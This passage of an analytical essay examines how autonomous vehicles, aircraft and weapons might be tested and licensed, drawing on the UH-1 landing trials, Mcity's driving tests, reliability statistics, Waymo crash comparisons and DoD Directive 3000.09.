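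Supporters also disagree about how far to follow the human model. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, also at Michigan, argued in 2015 for a licensing test because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, much as abilities differ between people (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars*). But they saw less use for a learner's period. A teenager who drives in good weather gets better at driving in bad weather, whereas a car would need a software update, although machine learning might change that (Fortune, 2015). This objection doesn't rule out Tate and colleagues' staged licence, because its early stages limit the danger even if the machine learns nothing from them.

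### From Quantico to the desert

The UH-1 trials offer a rare chance to compare how a machine performed in a controlled test with how it performed in the field. If an examiner had treated the Quantico flights as a check ride and scored only the contract's requirements, he or she would have passed the software that later struggled at Twentynine Palms.

| | Quantico, controlled | Twentynine Palms, in the field |
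|---|---|---|
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Approaches in the official count of aborts | 0 | 0 |
| Times the pilot intervened, as described in the text | Two spots too close to a road or people; one landing moved closer to visitors | One landing beside sandbags; one delivery of water |
| Decisions that would have been unsafe, in the researchers' judgement | None | None |

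On the second flight at Quantico, the software found a valid landing spot, but the safety pilot took over and landed nearer to senior Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. The software had no information about the officers. On the first desert flight, it examined four landing zones and found only two acceptable. The pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed in the zones the software rejected, although this would have needed careful judgement and close crew coordination.

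The official counts omit most of this. Costello and colleagues counted an abort only when the pilot stopped an approach for safety or because the system had broken a requirement, so the takeovers for the sandbags and the water don't appear. For the field flights, they also recorded whether the pilot agreed with the landing spot the software had chosen. The flight with two rejected zones shows agreement in every column because the pilot accepted the spots where the helicopter landed. The table and the text also differ slightly, with 47 field landings in one and 46 in the other. Without a count of all approaches and takeovers, nobody can calculate how often the software's judgement differed from the pilot's.

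Even so, the controlled flights seem to have correctly predicted that the helicopter would land safely, but they gave little warning that it would reject usable ground or misinterpret what the Marines wanted. The safety prediction deserves some caution because a pilot on board took over several times, so nobody saw what the software would have done next.

The result also applies to a particular kind of machine. The UH-1's software followed programmed limits, whereas Roboff was writing about neural networks, which could fail differently. A network trained on pictures of military landing zones might recognise the sandbags as a marker, but it might also mistake a real obstacle for one. The trial shows that a controlled test can miss poor judgement, but it doesn't show that every later system has the same faults as this software from 2017.

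AI has since flown faster aircraft. In late 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let it control the X-62A in what The Air Current describes as tightly constrained conditions. Such a flight shows that software can handle a fighter, but it doesn't answer the question raised by the desert trial. No later trial appears to have compared the same landing software in controlled and field conditions with a pilot's judgement as the standard.

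### Google's road test in Nevada

In May 2012 Nevada gave a Google self-driving car a road test in Las Vegas and then issued a licence for testing on public roads with people on board. State records that the journalist Mark Harris later obtained show that Google chose the test route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. Google's engineers had to take control twice.

An examiner can infer something about how a candidate drives outside the test only if the candidate doesn't choose what is tested. A pupil who picks the exam questions may get full marks while knowing little else. Google's choice was reasonable for an experimental car that was going to carry trained staff, but the result was poor evidence of how the car would drive on any other road. The state could have limited the licence to roads and weather like those in the test.

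Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week by 2025, according to Liu and McGuire. The company had rewritten and retested its software many times since the Nevada test, so this success doesn't show that the test worked. When Liu called for a national driving test for driverless cars in 2024, the United States still had none, and only a few states had their own requirements.

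### Mcity's two-part test

Mcity has tried to build a driving test suited to machines. An earlier version used a library of 50 common situations that lead to crashes, and Mcity demonstrated seven of them to officials and companies. The current version has two parts, the first of which is the Driver Licensing Test, which checks the car's basic competence in set situations. For such a test, Liu suggests situations such as turning left across traffic without a green arrow and giving way to a small pedestrian. The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in simulated traffic with unusually many dangerous situations, then estimates how often it would crash in normal traffic.

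*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 situations in the licensing test. In the other part of the assessment, it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers.

The team then repeated the Driving Intelligence Test with a real car. The car drove alone on Mcity's track while a computer added virtual vehicles to what the car perceived. These vehicles also reacted to the car, so the team could stage collisions without damaging anything. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a variety of crashes over several laps, consistent with those in simulation. In one, the car had the right of way, so an examiner who checked only whether it obeyed the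 rules would have found no fault, but it could have avoided the collision by acting earlier.

These results show why a machine's driving test should differ from a person's. A car that crashes once every 332 miles on average has about a 91% chance of finishing a 30-mile road test without crashing, so an ordinary test would usually miss a very dangerous driver. Mcity's test detects the problem because it concentrates on the situations in which crashes happen. Few human learners could complete such a long test, but a company can run it in simulation and apply the result to every car with identical software.

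The agreement between simulation and track is encouraging, but both used the kinds of traffic that Mcity had designed, so it doesn't show how a car would respond to anything else. The failure of one weak system also doesn't show that a car with a high score will be safe. To show that, Mcity would have to test several systems, including good ones, and compare their scores with their later records on the road. No such comparison appears to have been published. Liu and McGuire write that the licensing test also revealed several faults in commercial systems that required software changes, but they don't give scores. They also run the facility and helped to develop the test, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

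### Scoring the pilot's interventions

Test pilots already have a good way to turn judgement into numbers, the Cooper-Harper scale, which reached its present form in 1969. Before the scale, each manufacturer had its own way of rating how well an aircraft handled. A pilot using the scale answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable, and arrives at a number from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The rating is still a pilot's opinion, but pilots who use the same questions can compare their opinions.

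Robert Joslin, a former military test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, wants to do the same for aircraft flown by AI. His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale, published in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), scores what a human pilot had to do when the automation fell short. A rating of 1 or 2 means the pilot prevented an inconvenience, 3 or 4 minor damage or injury, and 5 or 6 major damage, serious injury or death. Odd ratings mean the pilot followed an existing procedure, and even ratings mean the pilot had to improvise.

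For licensing, it is useful to know whether pilots who keep rescuing a machine are following a standard procedure or improvising. Developers can probably program a standard procedure, but if the pilots have to improvise, the machine lacks something that nobody has yet written down. Joslin's examples of improvisation include the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River after a flock of geese disabled both engines.

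Joslin (2026) tried the scale on incidents that airline and other pilots had voluntarily reported to a US safety database, because he had no access to confidential flight-test reports. He presented the results to a flight-test safety workshop in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions*. He searched for words related to "automation" and "intervention", then read the 139 reports he found and removed the irrelevant ones. The rest were rated from 1 to 5. One pilot got a 1 for slowing an aircraft that was flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250. Another got a 5 for taking over during an approach because the guidance showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway.

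This shows that one researcher could apply the scale to written accounts of ordinary automation. Joslin acknowledges that nobody had checked the accounts and that none was about AI. The study also doesn't show whether different pilots would give the same incident the same rating, or whether a machine that gets low ratings in one place would also get them in another.

The UH-1 flights also suggest that Joslin's ratings may not reflect how serious a machine's error is. Joslin's rules put any necessary intervention during an approach or landing in the top group, so the safety pilot's rejection of a landing spot close to people would be rated 5 or 6, the same as preventing a fatal crash. The takeover beside the sandbags exposed one of the clearest failures of judgement in the trials, but it might not count at all, because Joslin defines an intervention as an action to maintain safety margins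 and the pilot took over to refuel in the right place.

A safety pilot can also step in too early. The machine might have corrected its mistake a second later, and the rating can't show this. Engineers could check by replaying the moment in a simulator without the intervention. They would also need to count the flights on which nobody intervened, since five takeovers in ten flights is a much higher rate than five in 10,000.

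### An experiment to test the test

Roboff's analogy holds insofar as an examiner can learn a great deal from behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it. A bad failure, like Autoware's, is a good reason to refuse a licence. The analogy fails when an examiner treats a pass as evidence of abilities that the test didn't cover. Long experience has linked passing to those abilities in people, but for machines somebody has to establish the link by experiment, and it may differ from one kind of software to another.

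Such an experiment could use landing software from 30 developers. Examiners would give every system the same test at a controlled site and seal the scores. A separate team would design the second stage, set at places that neither the developers nor the examiners had seen. It might include sandbags used as markers, harmless shrubs, a thin cable and a person waving the helicopter away. A safety pilot would be on board, and the riskiest cases would take place in simulation. Experienced pilots would judge recordings of the decisions without knowing the scores from the first stage. Human pilots would go through both stages too, and the judges would not know which recordings were of human pilots.

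Suppose 20 systems pass the first stage and 10 fail. The table shows two possible outcomes of the second.

| | Serious errors among the 20 that passed | Serious errors among the 10 that failed | What an authority could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 2 systems (10%) | 7 systems (70%) | The test helps to predict behaviour in new conditions |
| Outcome B | 6 systems (30%) | 3 systems (30%) | The test says nothing about new conditions |

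Outcome A would support the analogy, especially if about 10% of the human pilots who passed also made serious errors. Outcome B would mean that the authority should license the systems only for conditions like those in the first stage. The 30 systems would need to be genuinely different, because systems from different developers could all make the same mistake if the developers had bought the same image-recognition software.

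The organisers would have to repeat the experiment once developers knew what the first stage contained and had practised for it, as people do for driving tests. A learner who practises parking for the test also gets better at parking elsewhere, but a developer might raise a system's score by tuning it to the test site. If scores rose in the second year but the systems still made as many errors in new places, the authority would need to keep changing the test.

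## How much testing is enough when it cannot be exhaustive

Even a test that predicts behaviour in new places can't include every scenario, so an examiner must decide how many to include. Suppose a landing decision depends on ten conditions, such as wind, light and slope, and testers try each at ten levels. Testing all 10 billion combinations at one per second would take about 317 years.

Ten thousand computers running simulations could finish the tests in 12 days, but the order of events adds many more combinations. Order matters because, as the Department of Defense pointed out in 2015, an autonomous system's decisions can depend on what it encountered earlier.

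### Why a licence doesn't require exhaustive verification

Developers don't test ordinary software exhaustively either. In its 2015 strategy, the Department of Defense calls the belief that they do a "misguided assumption". They put safety-critical software through checklists, quality steps and verification practices, which increase confidence in it without covering every case. (The strategy also says that the department tries to verify every possible state before it fields a system, but trying is different from succeeding.)

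Today's airliners and their pilots have not been tested in every situation either, so an authority that refused a licence for that reason alone would have to ground them too. As Tate and colleagues describe it, a licence means only that there is enough assurance for the purpose at hand.

This is a good argument against requiring exhaustive testing, but it doesn't show that any smaller amount is enough. A developer who had run three tests could use the same argument as one who had run three million.

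The gaps between tests also matter more for software than for many other products. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, engineers can be confident it will hold a 30-tonne one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software lacks this continuity. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a drone that flies safely in winds of 10 and 20 knots could still fail at 15.

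### How many tests without a failure

Statistics offers a way to choose a number. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
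|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would fail at least one of the 299 tests at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes them all has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before testing.

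It takes 299 tests to rule out a 1% failure rate whether the system could meet 10,000 situations or 10 billion, because the number of possible situations doesn't appear in the formula. A pollster likewise needs no larger sample for a larger country. The formula holds only if the testers draw situations at random from real use, in the proportions in which they occur, the system stays the same throughout, and the grader notices every failure.

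The UH-1 made 33 autonomous landings at Quantico without a safety problem. Even if those landings had been a random sample, they would rule out only a rate of unsafe landings above about 9%. Adding the 46 landings at Twentynine Palms lowers that limit to about 4%, or one landing in 27. The navy would never accept a pilot who landed unsafely that often, so its confidence in a pilot must come from other evidence as well.

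For failures that can happen at any moment, testers count hours instead. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/*T*, with 95% confidence. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines running day and night more than 340 years.

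### Retaking the test

Pilots can retake a failed check ride, and developers will want the same right. Suppose a system fails 2% of scenarios and must pass all 100 scenarios in a test. Its chance of passing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it makes five independent attempts, each with new scenarios, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)⁵, or about 51%. A developer who could make 33 attempts in private and report only the best would almost certainly have a pass to report.

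The authority can compensate for repeated attempts by making the test longer. Keeping this system's overall chance of passing down to 5% takes 149 scenarios if the developer has one attempt, and 227 per attempt if it has five. The authority also has to know about every attempt, including any the developer makes in its own simulator using the official scenarios.

Banning retakes would be too harsh, because good systems can also fail by chance. A system that fails only one scenario in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of failing somewhere in the 299-scenario test, although its failure rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. The authority could instead allow one failure from the start, but the test would then need 473 scenarios to still rule out a 1% failure rate.

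If the developer changes the software between attempts, the earlier passes no longer count in full, even though the new version may be better. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only direct way to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing one.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from a critical system. Such a strict limit makes sense for a whole fleet. Over 30 years, 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in total, so a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

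Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of the system, the average wait for a single failure would be more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it would be 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

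Testers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. But the last of those faults would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear.

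Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less.

A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. To establish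 how often the versions fail together, testers would need the same impossibly long test they were trying to avoid.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compared autonomous cars with US drivers, whose 2013 rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
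|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before selling their cars, developers could not prove by test driving alone that the cars would kill fewer people. Test driving is much more useful for assessing injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

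### Starting with some confidence

These calculations assume that nothing is known about the machine except its test record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who has worked on Kalra and Paddock's problem calls this assumption unrealistic. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, the researcher argues, so it makes more sense to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had.

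Bayesian inference does this by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it with the test results. According to Littlewood and Strigini, without useful prior evidence, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Testers who wanted an even chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

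Strong prior evidence shortens the test, but experts can rarely give a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most ε, and the authority wants to know whether the rate is at most a higher limit, *p*. The method assumes that a good car has a rate of exactly ε and that a bad car is only just worse than *p*, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the probability that the car meets the authority's limit is at least

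θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

The next table sets *p* at Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers and ε at a tenth of that.

| Engineers' initial confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a fatal crash for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

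With 90% initial confidence, the car needs 76 million miles of driving instead of 275 million. With 50%, it needs more than 275 million because the method is cautious. With 95%, it would need no driving, so the argument is mostly about whether the initial confidence is justified.

A good record with earlier products could justify some initial confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would justify 90% confidence. But success here means that the product reached the required safety, which would itself take a very long record to establish. The new product must also be similar to the old ones. Formal proofs could also raise the initial confidence, as far as their assumptions hold.

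This simple version of the method would also stop working after a fatal crash. The engineers have said only that a good car's fatal crash rate is at most ε, so it could be zero. Under the most pessimistic assumption, good cars never have fatal crashes, and a single one would prove that this car was bad. To continue, the engineers would have to state a realistic lower limit for a good car's rate.

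### Simulating the dangerous moments

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test saves time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and testers simulate only those moments. After 2,995 runs without a collision, they can be 95% confident that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 of these children. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit of one such collision per 100 million miles, which would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving to establish.

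In general, if dangerous event *i* happens *f*ᵢ times per mile and the car crashes in a fraction *c*ᵢ of those events, its crash rate is the sum of the products *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. Simulation measures *c*ᵢ, but *f*ᵢ has to be measured on real roads. If children run out every 10,000 miles, the true limit is ten times worse. The simulated children must also move, and appear to the sensors, like real ones. The sum covers only events that somebody thought to include. Even if each of 100 kinds of event is limited to one crash in 100 million miles, the total could reach one crash in a million miles.

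Computers can also run tests faster than real time, although this helps some systems more than others. Flight-control software may receive ten or more inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli saw little chance of speeding up its tests enough. The UH-1's landing software chooses a spot only once or a few times per flight. At one simulated choice a second, one computer could test 3 million choices in about 35 days, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million if the simulation is accurate.

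In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the oracle that grades the results. If the oracle can't recognise a bad landing spot, running 3 million tests instead of 30 won't reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about similar systems.

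### Narrower licences and lower demands

A restricted licence also reduces the number of tests needed. If it cuts each of the ten conditions from ten levels to three, the number of combinations falls from 10 billion to 59,049, which testers could run in about 16 hours at one a second. These tests would be exhaustive only for the listed conditions and levels. A drone could still fail because of something that isn't on the list, such as low sun shining into its camera.

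For a random sample, narrowing the licence doesn't change the number of tests. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 tests whether the drone flies in all weathers or only in light winds. But a narrower licence makes it easier for testers to make the sample resemble real use, and the drone is more likely to pass. The authority may also be able to accept a higher failure rate if the drone flies only over empty land, where an accident would do less harm.

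Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. UK nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety systems. Testers can check that rate with about 30,000 realistic demands, which is a lot of work but possible. Like run-time guards, the separate systems help only if they don't fail at the same time as the software.

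### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo's driverless cars have now driven enough miles to try out some of these calculations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared the cars' record over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers for 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly, and that an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes overall.

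*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They submitted it to a journal in July 2026. They read the reports of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with those over 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. A ratio of 0.32 in the table means that Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

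| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
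| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that 64 crashes should give a rate accurate to within about 25%, which closely matches the interval for all crashes. The pedestrian figure comes from a single crash, so its interval runs from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more. It does not show that Waymo's cars are safer around pedestrians.

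The two studies' cyclist figures seem to conflict. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the peer-reviewed study found 82% fewer cyclist crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues found no reduction. Different counting methods may explain part of the difference. Waymo must report any incident involving a cyclist, however minor, while people often don't report such incidents to the police. Kusano and colleagues add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues also counted only three Waymo crashes, so one more or fewer would change their result considerably.

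The large overall reduction is harder to dismiss because studies with different methods agree on it, but it doesn't reflect driving skill alone. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The comparison is also with average drivers, whereas Britain and the United Nations chose a careful and competent driver as their standard. If a careful driver crashes a third as often as the average driver, Waymo's cars would do only about as well as the careful one.

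This study still covers too few miles to judge the rate of fatal crashes. At the human rate, drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on average, and about a one in three chance of having none. By the 3/*T* rule, Waymo's record of no fatal crashes rules out only a rate more than about 2.7 times the human one.

The fleet has driven much farther since then. EVwire reports that Waymo's March 2026 safety update covered more than 220 million miles, and that the cars were adding over 4 million a week. If the human rate from Teoh and colleagues' study applied to all 220 million miles, human drivers would have had about five fatal crashes. Waymo's cars would then be safer, at 95% confidence, if they had been in no more than one fatal crash, regardless of fault. With two, the difference could be chance. Waymo's own safety figures don't show how many fatal crashes its cars were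 in, because they combine fatal and serious-injury crashes into one category, which had 92% fewer crashes than for human drivers.

Waymo had far less evidence in 2020, when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. Even with no injury crashes, that distance would be enough to rule out only injury-crash rates above about 40 per million miles, more than 30 times the rate for human drivers in Phoenix the following year. Confidence in the cars at that stage had to come mainly from simulations, engineering evidence and earlier miles with a trained operator on board.

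## Whether safety can be judged before the mission

Waymo's cars drove with trained operators on board before carrying the public without them. A safety gate would make this kind of precaution a formal first step, before tests of mission performance. The gate goes further than IDA's licence, which covers safety and effectiveness together, because it depends on an examiner being able to tell whether a machine is safe before anyone has decided what it will be used for.

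### Why safety might come first

Live tests put people at risk from the first flight. By its second flight at Quantico, the UH-1 had a safety pilot aboard and senior officers waiting near its landing zone. If new software causes an accident once in 200 flights, and testers need 400 flights to measure its mission performance, they should expect two accidents before they know whether the system is useful.

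A single safety standard could also serve many missions. Suppose establishing safety takes 3,000 tests, and each of five missions requires another 300. Testers would need 4,500 tests in total if they established safety once, but 16,500 if they started again for each mission. This saving depends on the safety evidence applying to all five missions, which critics doubt.

Separate decisions also make it harder to excuse a dangerous system because it is useful. Imagine a panel that marks each system out of 10 for safety and for mission performance, and approves any with an average of at least 7. A drone that scored 4 for safety and 10 for performance would pass. If the panel had to decide on safety first, it would reject the drone before considering its performance.

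Delay can also be dangerous. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and approvers should issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. If enemy drones attack a base every week, a month-long safety review may lead to deaths that the equipment could have prevented, and a strict safety gate would not take those deaths into account.

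Completing safety tests before starting mission tests also conflicts with Pentagon guidance. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends evaluating autonomous systems in the context of their missions, with overlapping stages of testing. The authority could still rule on safety before the first live flight, because testers can collect evidence about safety and mission performance at the same time. For example, simulated supply runs could show both whether a drone avoids people and whether it delivers on time.

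### A cargo drone with a casualty to collect

A cargo drone might pass a basic flying test by following its route, avoiding obstacles and waving off (abandoning the approach and climbing away) whenever it is unsure about a landing zone. The examiner counts every wave-off as safe because the only consequence is that some parcels arrive late.

Commanders then want to use the drone to collect wounded soldiers. Drones already help to evacuate casualties in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS. Someone might now die because of a wave-off. The UH-1 trials included a milder version of this problem. The safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver water that the Marines badly needed, but a drone with no crew would have nobody aboard to do that.

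Let *r* be the chance that a landing ends in an accident, *H* the number of people the accident would kill, and *W* the expected number of extra deaths if the drone waves off. To keep expected deaths as low as possible, the drone should wave off when *rH* is greater than *W*, which means when

r > W/H.

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the task.

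| Task | Expected deaths from waving off (*W*) | Deaths in an accident (*H*) | Wave off if the chance of an accident exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parcels | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Collecting a casualty in a stable condition | 0.01 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Collecting a casualty who is bleeding heavily | 0.15 | 3 | 5% |

Suppose dust gives a drone's landing approach a 1% chance of ending in an accident. The drone should abort the landing if it is carrying parcels or collecting a stable casualty, but it should land if the casualty is bleeding heavily. The aircraft, dust and ground are the same in each case, so an examiner can't judge whether the decision is right without knowing the mission.

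A very cautious drone could pass the basic test and still do a lot of harm in this job. Suppose it crashes once in 10,000 landings and waves off one approach in five. On flights to collect heavily bleeding casualties, crashes would cause an average of 0.0003 deaths per flight, and wave-offs would cause 0.03, 100 times as many. Some of those wave-offs would be justified, but a test that counts only crashes can't show how many.

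Supporters of a safety gate could reply that the authority should set a ceiling on risk for every mission. For example, it could forbid the drone to land whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. This would protect people on the ground who never agreed to take a risk for the casualty. It would also mean abandoning the casualty when the risk was 2%, even though landing would save more lives on average. An authority might accept that loss because the drone's estimates could be wrong, and because commanders who want a landing have a reason to exaggerate the harm of waiting.

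Pressure to complete the mission also changes the conditions in which the drone flies. Commanders may send it through weather they would avoid if it were only delivering parcels. Suppose it has an accident once in 10,000 landings in clear air and once in 100 in dust. If 1% of the test landings are dusty, the overall rate will be about one accident in 5,000 landings. If 30% of the evacuation landings are dusty, the rate will be about one in 330, even though the software is the same.

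An examiner can avoid this mistake by certifying separate rates for clear air and dust, which the authority can combine for each mission. But this works only for hazards that the test included. On an evacuation, soldiers might run towards the drone with a stretcher, or the enemy might jam its radio. Most unmanned systems today need a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS notes that many fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. A test on a range without jamming wouldn't reveal that weakness unless the testers cut the link.

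### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

A weapon is supposed to cause harm, so testers can't define its safety as the absence of harm. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets US policy for weapons that, once active, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its guidelines are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers unacceptable harm to others nearby.

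A weapon cannot pass by never attacking, because the directive's definition of failure specifically excludes achieving the lowest possible risk that way. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives".

Directive 3000.09 therefore judges safety and mission performance together. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the first review, they examine the design and the plans for testing it. Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures. They also check that:

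- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
- operators have adequate training and can understand the controls;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with a way of monitoring changes in how and where people use the weapon;
- lawyers have completed a review.

Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

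"Fielding" in the directive means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Live tests can therefore begin before the second review, and other safety rules have to protect people nearby. The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover the cargo drone, but the Department of Defense recommends applying its testing principles to all autonomous systems.

Testers can check some aspects of a weapon's safety before they know its mission. Under the directive, a weapon must keep its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and must stop or ask an operator if it can't. Testers could draw any boundary on a range, move a simulated target across it and see whether the weapon breaks off its attack. It is much harder to test in advance whether the weapon will attack the right people inside the boundary, because that depends on what the commander wants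 and who else is there.

Human Rights Watch (2023) finds similar shortcomings in the directive and its 2012 predecessor. It points out that the directive's own list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, which a test of the weapon alone could miss. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both drones and the software that chooses targets and directs drones. This matters for a safety gate because a drone that has passed every test can still attack the wrong vehicle if other software sends it there.

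Some of these requirements may have changed since March 2026, when the January 2023 text was still the latest (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

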